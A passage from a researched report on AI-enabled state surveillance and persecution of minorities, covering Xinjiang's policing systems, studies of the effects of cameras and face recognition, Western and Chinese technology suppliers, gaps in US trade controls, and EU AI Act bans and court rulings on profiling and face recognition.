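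A year after buying the software, police departments also hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is the best evidence that AI saves police labour, at least for ordinary city policing.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer paper presented at a conference in August 2026, supports the finding about cameras. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street images from China and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more capacity for face recognition had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. Having more cameras alone made no reliable difference to the number of protests in a city. The paper suggests this is because face recognition lets police identify organisers and act before a protest grows.

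Both studies count unrest rather than arrests, so neither measures persecution, and neither separates results for minorities from those for the Han majority. Beraja and colleagues also left out contracts signed by provincial governments, which accounted for almost 40 percent of Xinjiang's police AI contracts. Even with those contracts included, the results for Xinjiang would be hard to interpret, because police were buying face recognition while officials were detaining people in camps, and either could have stopped people protesting. A count of protests would also miss the many Uyghurs detained for things like prayer or phone calls.

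### Cameras and political prisoners

Xu's study of the Golden Shield, a digital surveillance network that Chinese police built in stages, comes closer to measuring persecution because it measures arrests. The first stage connected population records to identity card scanners in places such as hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted person booked a ticket to Beijing to petition the central government, the system notified the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip.

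Xu compared changes in counties that had the system with changes in counties that did not, and attributed the difference to the system. The first comparison covered about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007. Depending on the method, counties that had completed the system by 2005 later spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. Those figures exclude the cost of the system, most of which the central government paid. Xu argues that digital surveillance relies less on human agents, but in this case local governments spent more on the institutions that employ those agents.

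For the second stage, police installed street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted 4,531 detentions from 2006 to 2017 in a database of political prisoners kept by a US congressional commission. On average, each pilot county detained about 0.1 more activists a year than it otherwise would have, compared with an average of 0.13 across all counties. Xu calls this almost a doubling. It amounts to one more detention per county every ten years, or roughly 63 a year across all the pilot counties. The gap had closed by 2017, perhaps because police had already arrested most dissidents or because people had learned to hide their views.

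The result held when Xu excluded Xinjiang, Tibet and Beijing, so heavy repression in those places does not explain it. But the study provides very little evidence about what surveillance did to Uyghurs or Tibetans. Its database has about 5,000 detentions from 12 years, while officials in southern Xinjiang sent three times as many people to camps in one week of June 2017. Because the database misses detentions on that scale, it cannot be used to measure their causes.

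Xinjiang also fits poorly with Xu's explanation of the results. Xu argues that a dictator who cannot identify his real opponents has to keep everyone content with welfare and public services, while one who can identify them saves money by arresting only those few. Welfare spending did grow more slowly in the counties with the system. But in Xinjiang, officials had far more information than before and detained far more people, often for trivial reasons, so better information makes repression more selective only if the leaders want it to be. Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that are trying to prevent mass protest and seldom repress people indiscriminately.

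### Targeted killing in Syria

Gohdes (2014) sorted killings in the Syrian civil war into targeted ones, in which the attackers chose particular people, and untargeted ones such as shelling. In provinces where the internet was fully accessible, 1 in 4 killings was targeted, compared with fewer than 1 in 10 in provinces without internet access. *Repression Technology* (Gohdes 2020) argues that a government that leaves the internet on can spy on its users and learn whom to attack, especially in areas it does not fully control. Cutting the connection makes it harder for opponents to organise, but the government loses that information.

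These are shares, so they do not show that surveillance led to more deaths. If 100 of 400 victims in one province were targeted and 90 of 1,000 in another, the number of people targeted would be almost the same. Heavy fighting may also have caused both the shelling and the loss of internet access, though a government might choose to use the two together for the reasons Gohdes gives.

If an army shells a village because of its inhabitants' religion, the deaths would count as untargeted even though the army targeted the group, because it did not target individuals. Internet surveillance could help such an army find members of the group who live among other people, but Gohdes's figures do not measure that.

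### Xinjiang hired people as well

Xinjiang hired security staff on an enormous scale, which suggests that software did not simply replace people there. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reported in March 2017 that the region had recruited nearly 90,000 police officers since the 2009 riots and had increased its public security budget by 356 percent. In September it reported that 95 percent of the security jobs then on offer were for assistant police, to staff an estimated 7,500 "convenience police stations". At about 12 assistants per station, these would need 90,000 people, some of whom may already be counted in the earlier total.

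Zenz and Leibold (2019) found in *Securitizing Xinjiang* that assistant police jobs paid well and required little education, which attracted many minority applicants. The state was therefore paying Uyghurs to police other Uyghurs. A persecuting state can hire local people, and a family with few other sources of income may find the offer hard to refuse. This weakens the argument that such a state needs software because it cannot get local people to cooperate.

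Home visits required even more people. According to Human Rights Watch (2018), the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents since 2014, and in October 2016 they started a second campaign, called "pairing up", with about 110,000 officials. It soon grew to more than a million. The Irish Times' *‘Become family’* reported that each of these officials had to stay with a family for at least five days every two months. At 30 days a year each, a million officials would mean about 82,000 living in other people's homes on an average day.

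Amnesty International's *In-person surveillance by local government officials* cites a former resident called Aiman, who said officials divided households into "targeted", "trusted" and "ordinary". Targeted households, which usually had relatives in the camps, got more visits from officials and more electronic surveillance.

The software used in Xinjiang gave officials "missions", so it mostly directed labour instead of replacing it. Shenzhen, a city outside Xinjiang, also relies on human labour. *Weaving the Net* studies the workers whom the city has recruited since 2013 to collect data every day for its "Smart Brain", partly to manage migrants.

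Beraja and colleagues found the opposite pattern in hiring, but police in most Chinese cities had a different task from police in Xinjiang. A city that wants to prevent protests can replace some patrols with face recognition. The authorities in Xinjiang wanted to know how every household prayed, which they could not learn from cameras.

The staffing figures are consistent with the IJOP having had some effect. Without it, the same officials might have had to search paper files or known less about people who moved between districts. To measure its effect, researchers would need a region with the same leaders and policy but no platform, and none exists. Without the IJOP, officials might still have detained as many people by relying on quotas and denunciations, but they would probably have detained different people.

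### Software that watches the officials

Junior officials in large staffs avoid tedious or unpleasant work, and their superiors cannot see what they do all day. Software may be better at monitoring them. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes how Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, studied this problem using 51,611 Chinese procurement contracts. Chinese cities employ "grid workers", who each watch the households in a small area and settle disputes. Many now have to carry phones that track their location and upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Protests fell by a statistically significant amount in cities that monitored their grid workers this way.

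Zhang's finding changes the argument about refusal, because a state may not need to get rid of officials who would shirk or show mercy if it can make them afraid to do so. But software can prove that an official visited a house more easily than it can prove that the visit report is true. The official in Xinjiang who asked whether a villager had been working in the fields, entered a yes and left would have passed any location check. Zhang also studied protests in general, so the result may not carry over to work that officials find morally repugnant.

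### Whether newer models change the balance

Chinese surveillance systems still had serious weaknesses in 2020. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed about 76,000 government procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to mid-May 2020. It found a huge expansion in equipment, but coordination between systems was "partial at best" and the systems' effectiveness was uncertain. A county could own thousands of cameras that did not share data with the next county.

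*Hardwired Repression* (2026), by the American research group C4ADS, describes the data centres that now store and process biometric data, communications and records of behaviour, and calls them the foundation of China's surveillance system. Data centres make it easier to combine records from many places, but their existence does not show that police have combined them. Much has changed since ChinaFile's broad assessment, and nobody has repeated it for 2026, so its findings are a poor guide to how well the systems work today.

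Current AI models could remove some of the obstacles. They can write the code that connects incompatible databases and read officials' free-text reports. They can also monitor calls in languages that few officers speak, though less reliably in Uyghur or Tibetan. A platform with these abilities would need fewer clerks and translators.

How many security staff a state can replace with AI depends on how much of their work is done at a desk. Suppose a district has 1,000 security staff, of whom 300 watch screens, read files and write reports, while 700 patrol, visit homes and guard detainees. If AI models did all the desk work perfectly, the district would still need 700 people. But the 300 may include the hardest to replace, such as loyal officers who understand the minority's language. Without them, the other 700 might have little idea whom to arrest. AI could therefore remove an important obstacle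 to persecution even if it replaced few staff, particularly in a state that has many soldiers but few people who know the group.

Pei's argument about labour is strongest for the work that machines still can't do in someone's home or at a prison gate, and weaker for analysis, where the technology has improved most since the period he and ChinaFile studied.

### Self-censorship

People who think the state is watching them may stop praying, phoning relatives or speaking their language in public, even if nobody looks at the recordings. This effect depends on how accurate people believe the system is, rather than its actual accuracy.

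A man might stay away from a prayer meeting because he thinks his chance of being detained is 5 percent if he goes and 1 percent if he stays at home. If the platform picked people at random, his chance might be 3 percent either way, and staying at home wouldn't make him safer. He can't learn the real rates, so he will stay at home as long as he believes that the system can tell who attended. A government therefore gains from exaggerating what its software can do. Human Rights Watch reports that Chinese authorities say their systems target terrorists "with precision", and calls that claim wildly inaccurate.

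The street camera study offers some evidence that people adapt to surveillance they can see. In the most heavily monitored places, cameras reduced protest within 200 metres, and some of it seemed to move 200 to 400 metres away. Cameras had no effect farther out. Religious life can similarly move from a mosque to a private house, but this offered less protection in Xinjiang because officials were also staying in people's homes.

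Xu points out that when people hide their opinions, the authorities learn less about them, so a dictator may prefer to keep repression quiet. That makes sense if he wants to find his opponents before they organise. He has less reason to be discreet if he wants a minority to give up its religion, since people who stop practising out of fear are doing what he wants.

Nobody has measured how much of the decline in public religious life among Uyghurs came from fear of surveillance. Officials also banned many practices and imprisoned people for them, and residents cannot safely tell researchers why they stopped. The effect of surveillance may be large, but there is no good way yet to separate it from the effect of the bans and imprisonment.

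### Blaming the machine

Software can also make it easier for officials to do things they would hesitate to do on their own judgment. A policeman who is reluctant to accuse a neighbour may find it easier to visit someone whose name is on a list. Here too, the list need not be accurate. Officials in Xinjiang who believed that the IJOP could not be wrong would have had the same excuse if it had chosen names at random.

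Sania and colleagues found that systems involving many organisations spread accountability among them. They also found that human review often fails because the people responsible for it do not follow the rules. As a result, everyone who helped make a decision can deny responsibility for it. The developer can say that the software only makes recommendations, the officer can say that he followed its output, and the commander can say that an officer checked every case.

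Officials could avoid feeling responsible for persecution before computers. Dutch clerks could tell themselves that they were only keeping accurate records, and any official can blame orders from above. It is also hard to know how many officials would have refused without the software. Fear of punishment may explain most of the obedience in Xinjiang, with the software giving officials a justification they could accept.

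The same systems can leave better evidence of who did what than an informer's spoken tip, which leaves no record. The IJOP app logs which official submitted a form and where they were at the time. An official who blames the software may therefore have left proof of their own role, although the government they worked for usually controls the logs.

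## Who supplies the technology, and whether trade controls work

Officials can blame the software for a wrongful detention, and the companies behind it can blame the officials. Many suppliers never deal with the police. A chip maker, for example, sells to a computer maker, which sells to a distributor, which sells to the firm contracted to install the system.

In October 2024 a vocational school in Yanqi, a county in Xinjiang, ordered a "smart campus" for about $113,000. According to C4ADS, the order included 15 Hikvision face recognition terminals, five for the canteen and ten for building entrances, each able to store 50,000 faces. If a student breaks curfew, the system sends staff an alert with a photograph. Ten computers from Asus, a Taiwanese company, were to process the faces with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics cards. The school belongs to the Xinjiang Production and Construction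 Corps (XPCC), a paramilitary body that runs farms, companies and cities. The United States had sanctioned both the XPCC and Hikvision years earlier, but the graphics cards were ordinary home computer models, too weak to fall under American chip controls.

Police usually buy from an installer. Namgyal's *Digital Surveillance in Tibet* (2026) found that in Tibetan areas the installer is often China Mobile or China Telecom, the state-owned phone companies, which build and maintain the networks behind police cameras. Police get drones through resellers. Tibet Watch's *Eyes Above the Plateau* (2026) identified equipment from DJI, the Chinese drone maker, in 12 contracts with security and government buyers in Tibetan areas, in packages worth about £2.8 million. All 12 contracts went through resellers, so DJI may have no contract with any of these buyers.

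### What the Associated Press found about American companies

American companies used to work much more closely with Chinese police. The Associated Press investigation that Kang reported in September 2025 concluded that these companies had "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state. The reporters interviewed more than 100 people and used tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases from a Chinese surveillance company, as well as classified blueprints that a whistleblower took out of China. ChinaFile also gave them over 4,000 procurement bids, according to the AP's *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role*.

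In 2011 IBM bought i2, a program that police use to analyse connections between people. It licensed Landasoft, a Shanghai company, to sell i2 to Chinese police. Landasoft then made its own version. "The platform is developed based on i2," one of its project managers wrote in an email. Landasoft signed contracts with the Xinjiang police in 2015, and its software powered the IJOP.

IBM replied that it had cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, had prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and had no record of i2 ever going to Xinjiang's public security bureau. Leaked emails show that IBM's agents sold i2 to Xinjiang police. Both accounts could be true if the agents didn't tell IBM who the customers were. IBM's withdrawal did not keep similar software from the police, because Landasoft could copy what it had been selling.

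Dell pitched more than its "all-race recognition" laptop to the Chinese police. In 2016 it boasted on WeChat that its services helped the internet police in "cracking down on rumormongers". In 2019 it hosted an industry summit in Xinjiang's capital, when mass detentions were well under way. Dell and VMware, then its subsidiary, sold cloud software and storage to police in Xinjiang and Tibet, or to bodies that supplied the police with data, as late as 2022.

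Marketing like Dell's weakens the usual defence of companies that make general-purpose equipment, which is that they cannot know what customers will do with it. So does Seagate's claim in 2022 that its hard drives would help Chinese police "control key persons", meaning people on police blacklists. Dell and Seagate both say they follow export rules. Thermo Fisher, which had advertised DNA kits as designed for Uyghurs and Tibetans, among others, told the reporters that the kits cannot distinguish specific ethnic groups. It ended its sales in Xinjiang in 2021 and in Tibet in 2024, but in 2025 it was still marketing kits to police elsewhere in China, according to the Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation*.

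The evidence that these companies sold to Chinese police is strong, but it is less clear that they broke the law. Raj Bhala, a trade law expert, told Kang that the findings raised concerns about "possible violations" but that he would need more facts. The phrase "designed and built" also describes the databases, servers and mapping software more accurately than the cameras, since Xinjiang officials favoured Chinese hardware.

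### Two studies of procurement records

Most of the sales Kang describes took place before 2020. C4ADS has studied what Chinese authorities ordered later. For its May 2026 report, it searched about 420,000 projects approved by the Xinjiang government and the XPCC for those that mentioned data centres. Documents from 2024 and 2025 listed Intel processors in several projects. Others required compatibility with Nvidia or AMD chips, or relied on products from Dell, HP, Microsoft, Cisco, VMware and QNAP, a Taiwanese storage company.

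C4ADS tells readers not to generalise from its two case studies, the Yanqi school and China Telecom's Xinjiang branch. A requirement that a system be compatible with Nvidia chips also does not prove that anyone bought the chips, and a data centre may be used for harmless work. The China Telecom branch's most expensive XPCC contract was for a medical insurance platform.

*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a September report from C4ADS, covers Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) puts the number of government records at 346,298, nearly half of them from Inner Mongolia. According to *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026), the researchers searched for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and flagged any record with at least two. A single term might appear in an unrelated purchase,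 such as an order for school computers.

In Xinjiang this produced 368 contracts. The leading supplier, Xinjiang Zhixiang Technology, had 14, China Mobile's local branch had 10, and CCS Public Information Industry had seven. Together these three had only 8 percent of the contracts, so a government that wanted to sanction the installers would have to name many companies.

Kondi found that police bureaus were the main buyers across the four regions, and that they were acquiring AI tools for biometric identification, largely through Chinese distributors, especially the three biggest phone companies. Hikvision and its competitor Uniview remained major manufacturers despite American sanctions. The finding about buyers is hard to reconcile with the Xinjiang figures, which list police bureaus as the buyer in only 55 of 368 contracts, or 15 percent. Police bureaus may still be the largest single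 group of buyers, or other offices may buy on their behalf. C4ADS acknowledges that the authorities may also keep their most sensitive contracts off public websites.

European companies sell to these police forces too. According to Tatlow and Feng, a subsidiary of the French company Thales got more than $10 million in 2021 and 2023 for supplying Hong Kong's police with fingerprint and palm print systems.

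### What the sanctions forbid

The main American trade control is the Commerce Department's Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send American hardware, software or technology to an organisation on the list. In 2019 the department added Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime, the speech recognition company iFlytek and the digital forensics company Meiya Pico, among others, over abuses in Xinjiang. The listing restricts what these companies can buy from the United States, but they can still sell to Chinese police.

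Several other measures sound similar but do different things.

| US measure | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Police equipment controls, after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989 | Exports to Chinese police of goods such as batons, shields and handcuffs | Security cameras, face recognition and most computers |
| Entity List | Exports to named organisations | Sales by those organisations, and exports to resellers not on the list |
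| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | American trading in a named company's shares | Exports to the company |
| AI chip controls, since 2022 | Exports to China of the most powerful AI chips | Ordinary processors and graphics cards |

The United States put China Telecom on its military-industrial list in 2021, and American investors had to give up their shares in the company. But C4ADS points out that China Telecom is not on the Entity List, so its Xinjiang branch, which runs at least four data centres, can still import most American equipment without a special licence.

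Listings can also come late. IPVM's *Uniview PRC China Investigation* found that Uniview had hundreds of projects across China, including some in Xinjiang and Tibet, and had supplied the government with software for tracking Uyghurs. The United States had by then acted against Hikvision, Dahua and Tiandy for similar work, but it did not sanction Uniview until late 2024. Months earlier, the American company Western Digital had promoted its partnership with Uniview at a police trade fair.

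### How restricted goods still arrive

Buyers can get around licence requirements by using intermediaries. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million. The sellers were often regional resellers not licensed to handle Nvidia products, and the chips were often buried in large orders for many kinds of goods. C4ADS lists Minzu University, where a state laboratory is building minority-language models, as one of the buyers. The university ordered a face recognition server, officially for smart classrooms.

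Companies can also rent computing power they are not allowed to import. *The U.S. keeps warning about China's surveillance tech threat* (Burke, Kang and Tau, 2025) describes how Chinese companies can train AI models on restricted chips through Amazon's and Microsoft's overseas services. Members of Congress tried to stop this four times in about a year, and failed each time after more than 100 lobbyists had tried to influence the proposals. Hikvision and Dahua use Amazon's cloud to sell networked surveillance outside China.

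American controls on police equipment have an older gap that let companies sell servers and software to the Chinese police, even as regulators warned sex shops not to ship novelty gold handcuffs to China. Lawmakers introduced bills to close the gap in five different years between 2006 and 2013, but all of them failed. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed restricting face recognition exports and barring many more police and intelligence bodies from receiving American goods. The proposal stalled after business groups objected.

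Lobbying is only part of the explanation. Kevin Wolf, who drafted an earlier version of the rule as a Commerce Department official, told Burke and colleagues that 99 percent of the uses of cameras and face recognition are "perfectly benign", and that banning cameras that can read a face would "blow up international trade". This is a good argument against banning a type of product, but a weaker one against banning sales to a type of buyer, such as a police bureau in Xinjiang. Exporters would then have to find out who each reseller is buying for.

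### Whether controls changed what police buy

Controls and bad publicity reduced American sales. Kang found that the flow of American technology slowed considerably from 2019. Nvidia and Intel helped China's three largest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras until the sanctions came. But sales did not end. Radio Free Asia's *China buys up US technology to keep tabs on its citizens* cites a report that police bodies in Xinjiang appeared to have bought at least 481 Seagate and Western Digital hard drives in 2022. Contracts to maintain older American equipment are still common throughout China.

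A fall in American sales may not reduce surveillance, because the police can buy Chinese products instead. Cellebrite, an Israeli company whose tools extract data from phones, has reportedly left the Chinese market. In *A Long Shadow* (2025), Tibet Watch expects police in Tibet to switch to tools from Meiya Pico, a Chinese company that had 45 percent of the country's digital forensics market in 2019, according to The Record. Despite being on the US Entity List, Meiya Pico won a contract to equip Tibet's police college with a forensics laboratory and a training system for offensive hacking.

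Controls can still make imported parts more expensive, but this matters little if the parts are a small share of a system's cost. If a police bureau's 100,000-yuan camera system includes 10,000 yuan of imported chips, and smuggling doubles their price, the system costs 10 percent more. Xinjiang more than quadrupled its security budget in the years after the 2009 riots, so it could easily have paid the extra 10 percent.

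Trade controls may work better on the most powerful AI chips, because developers need them in large numbers to train big models and Chinese substitutes are weaker. Restrictions could therefore delay projects such as a language model for reading Uyghur messages. But the evidence is mixed. C4ADS found 56 chips in university contracts, and it cites a Bloomberg analysis that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in Xinjiang and the neighbouring province of Qinghai. These plans do not show that anyone obtained the chips. The US government has also wavered on the restrictions. In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell some advanced chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

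None of this measures what the police would have bought without the controls. Kondi's Xinjiang records begin in September 2020, almost a year after Hikvision's listing, so they contain no earlier purchases for comparison. A better test would compare police purchases from Hikvision and Uniview from 2019 to 2024, when the United States had listed only Hikvision. If the listing hurt Hikvision's products, police should have moved towards Uniview. If the two companies' sales moved together, the listing probably made little difference to buyers.

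On the present evidence, the controls led some American companies to leave the business but did not stop Chinese police from equipping themselves. Kondi similarly argues that measures aimed at foreign manufacturers achieve less as China's own industry grows, and that governments should also target distributors and end users. Earlier controls might have achieved more. Valentin Weber, who studied Chinese police use of American technology, told Kang that China's own capability was once "close to zero".

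A company that stops selling to the police is no longer helping them, so withdrawal can be worthwhile even if the police are unaffected. But China has made leaving riskier. According to HRIC, a Chinese human rights organisation, regulations issued in April 2026 let the authorities investigate and penalise foreign companies that comply with Western sanctions against Chinese organisations.

### Chinese systems abroad

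China's surveillance companies are now large exporters, and some of their customers govern persecuted minorities. To show that a sale contributed to persecution, an investigator would need evidence that the equipment arrived and that police used it against the minority. Most published claims include evidence only of the sale.

The Perth USAsia Centre's *Surveillance for sale* reports that Huawei and Hikvision have supplied integrated surveillance systems to Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. Kang mentions sales to Iran and Russia in passing, without naming a product. A sale to Iran does not show that police used the equipment to find Baha'is, a minority Iran persecutes. In 2023, 37 British police forces disclosed 337 drones, at least 230 of them made by the Chinese company DJI.

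The Perth centre also calls the IJOP "a global model for integrated policing". This is a much bigger claim, because a city that buys Hikvision cameras does not also get the IJOP's files on a whole population. C4ADS describes only plans by China to serve Central Asian countries from data centres in Xinjiang, which could give Beijing access to those countries' data.

Jili (2026) argues in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short* that Chinese technology is part of a worldwide trade in intrusive tools and should not be treated as an exceptional threat. He believes most governments want to choose from both American and Chinese suppliers. The sales by IBM, Dell and Thales support his argument. A minority gains little if its government replaces a Chinese face-search system with an equally capable American one.

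The claim that China is exporting its surveillance to Afghanistan needs the most caution. The Taliban govern the Hazaras, a mostly Shia people with a long history of persecution, so a working copy of Xinjiang's system there would be very dangerous. Franco (2026) makes the claim in the headline and summary of a commentary, *Beijing's Uyghur Surveillance Model Is Being Exported to Afghanistan*. He is more cautious about the Xinjiang model as a whole, which he says "may not remain within China's borders". Closer relations between Beijing and the Taliban make a sale more likely but don't prove one. A contract or delivery record would establish that Afghanistan had bought Chinese equipment, but the Taliban would still need reliable identity records and a great many officials to run anything like the IJOP.

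## Laws and design choices meant to prevent persecution by data

Systems like the IJOP depend on reliable identity records, so some safeguards aim to keep dangerous records from being created, while others limit who can use them. Seltzer and Anderson reviewed the safeguards for population data and found that few are absolute, but each can make misuse more expensive or politically riskier.

### Leaving the group off the record

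Data minimisation is the principle of collecting only the data needed for a particular task. Shortly after the Second World War, Dutch authorities removed religion from the census and the population register. Rwanda's new government took ethnicity off identity cards after the genocide. In 1978 France passed a law against storing computer data that "directly or indirectly" reveals a person's racial origins or religious opinions, unless the person expressly agrees or another exception applies.

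Leaving ethnicity out of records protects people less when it can be inferred from other data, and how much less depends on what else sets the group apart. Hutu and Tutsi speak the same language and mostly share names and churches, so a guard from another region can learn very little about a person's ethnicity from a Rwandan identity card that no longer lists it. In France, many people of North African descent could be identified from names and birthplaces alone. French law covers data that reveal ethnicity indirectly, but a tax office can hardly work without names. In 2025 the French census added an optional question about where people's parents were born, which several unions and anti-racism groups urged people to leave blank.

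A government that has never recorded ethnicity can still train a classifier on names or faces that someone else has labelled. But officials who have to guess people's ethnicity will miss some members of the group and accuse some people outside it.

### Deleting records and keeping them apart

Deleting records limits what a later government can inherit. In the invented case of the Merrin, the education ministry had no need to keep ten years of forms about religious instruction. If schools had destroyed the forms each summer, the police would have found only the families with children at school that year. But deletion has to cover every copy. Bangladesh cannot recall the Rohingya records it gave to Myanmar, and a classifier will keep working after its developers delete its training photographs.

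Another method is to store names separately from sensitive facts. Seltzer and Anderson describe a survey that kept three files: one with answers but no names, one with names, and a "bridge" file that connected the two. The organisers kept the bridge file in a foreign country, where domestic courts could not order them to hand it over. Someone who seized the other two files would still have to work out who gave which answers, though in a small village a person's age and job might be enough to identify them.

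Spreading records over many offices is a weaker defence. Seltzer and Anderson mention that the Netherlands deliberately kept its population register decentralised. But in 1941 the German police got around this by ordering each municipality to hand over a list. A modern government could send such an order to every office in a day and, if the records share a national identity number, join them almost at once.

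Confidentiality laws seem to work well in normal times, according to Seltzer and Anderson, but a government can set them aside in a crisis. The US Congress set aside the secrecy of census records in both world wars. Statisticians also have codes of ethics, such as the principles the UN Statistical Commission adopted in 1994. A code gives a reluctant official something to cite when refusing an order, but it would have done little to restrain J. L. Lentz, who was eager to show what his Dutch register could do.

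Officials can also plan to destroy records before an invasion or a coup. The Dutch resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry only after deportations had begun. In August 2021 the Taliban took Kabul so quickly that they captured American biometric devices and inherited government databases. One payroll system for the army and police held about half a million records, including the names of relatives and of tribal elders who had vouched for recruits. A person familiar with it told *MIT Technology Review* that he knew of no policy for deleting its data, even if the Taliban took over.

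Encryption makes destroying records much faster. If an office stores the sensitive part of a register only in encrypted form, it can make every copy unreadable by destroying the key. Few officials would destroy the key on the rumour of a coup if that also stopped everyone's pension, so they would need a backup somewhere safe. Estonia already keeps copies of important registers on servers in Luxembourg. This plan works better against an invasion than against an elected government that gradually turns on a minority, because the officials who hold the key would work for the government that wants the data.

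### What the European Union bans

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, bans several tools that a state could use to persecute people. The table shows how three of these bans apply to police in an EU country, mostly following the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

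| What the police use | Do these three bans cover it? |
|---|---|
| A camera that infers passers-by's race or religion from their faces | Yes |
| Software that infers religion from names, headscarves or social media posts | No |
| A score that predicts, from a profile alone, whether someone will commit a crime | Yes |
| A forecast of which districts will have the most crime | No |
| A live face search of a crowd | Yes, with three exceptions |
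| A face search of recorded footage days later | No |

The EU AI Act's ban on inferring race or religion applies only to biometric data, such as faces and voices. Under the European Commission's guidelines, software that claims to detect race from a voice is banned, but software that sorts people by skin colour is not. The act's list of banned inferences includes race but not ethnic origin, so a company could argue that a "Uyghur" label is allowed, and the guidelines do not settle the point. The act also exempts the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The Commission gives the example of police sorting images of child sexual abuse to identify victims, but police searching old footage for members of a minority could try to rely on the same exemption.

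The ban on predicting crime covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, police may use a score to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Any elements beyond the profile must be "real, substantial, and meaningful", so adding a token fact is not enough. It is unclear whether the Roermond project would have broken this rule, since one of its criteria was probably a link to an earlier crime.

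The ban also does not cover forecasts for whole districts, although these can send police back to the same minority neighbourhoods. Predictions of administrative offences, which may include some kinds of benefit fraud, fall outside it too. A separate ban on social scoring can apply to welfare offices. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of an agency that uses ethnic origin to score the risk of fraud.

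Police may use live facial recognition in public places for only three purposes: to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The country must first pass a law that allows this. A judge or an independent authority must then approve each use, although in an emergency police can start immediately and apply for approval within 24 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under the guidelines, an officer who secretly photographs someone and immediately searches a database may also break the ban, so some uses of an app like Mobile Fortify could be illegal in Europe.

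In March 2025, six weeks after the bans took effect, Hungary's parliament let police use face recognition to identify people at prohibited gatherings, including Pride marches. Attending was only a minor offence. A live search for such an offence would break the EU ban, but a search of photographs the next day might not, because of the gap for recorded footage.

Migrants have less protection. Under the guidelines, a border crossing point is not a public place, so the ban on live face search does not apply there, although it normally applies in the street outside. The act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Court of Justice has held that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security, but the court's definition of national security includes preventing terrorism, which is China's stated reason for its policies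 in Xinjiang. Because the bans cover only systems sold or used in the EU, a European company could still build an ethnicity classifier for a foreign police force if export rules allowed it.

All three bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and were still in force in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, added two bans on AI-generated sexual images. These apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. But the amendment delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which cover many police tools that the bans don't. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement among the areas affected. Police and their suppliers now have until December 2027 to comply.

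Nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will enforce the bans. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reported no known formal action over a banned practice as of April. The Future of Privacy Forum found that, under older data protection law, regulators had pursued only private companies over comparable face recognition. The Dutch regulator, for instance, fined Clearview AI more than €30 million in 2024.

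### SyRI and Glukhin

Before the AI Act, courts had used the European Convention on Human Rights to restrict some of these tools. In 2020, a court stopped the Dutch welfare profiling system SyRI (System Risk Indication). The law behind it let government bodies combine 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits, to look for fraud. An intermediary replaced names with codes and ran a first analysis, and ministry inspectors then examined the people it had marked as higher risks. The government used SyRI in poor neighbourhoods and would not disclose its risk model.

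On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but found that this law did not strike a fair balance because outsiders could not check how the system worked. They also saw a risk that the system would discriminate against poorer people and people from immigrant families.

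The government kept SyRI's risk model secret, so the claimants could not have proved that the system discriminated. They did not have to prove this, and the secrecy helped them win the case. The state did not appeal, but in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed another law on sharing data between public bodies and companies, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

*Glukhin v. Russia* concerned Nikolay Glukhin, who rode the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted protester. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration. Russian law did not require police to record their use of face recognition, so Glukhin could not easily prove they had used it, but the European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had.

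On 4 July 2023 the court ruled that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. It found no pressing need to use a tool as intrusive as face recognition against a peaceful protester who had endangered nobody, but it did not reject all police use of the technology. By then the Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, had expelled Russia, and Russia had passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments. The ruling is still a precedent for the 46 countries that remain members.

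### Prosecuting people who supply the tools

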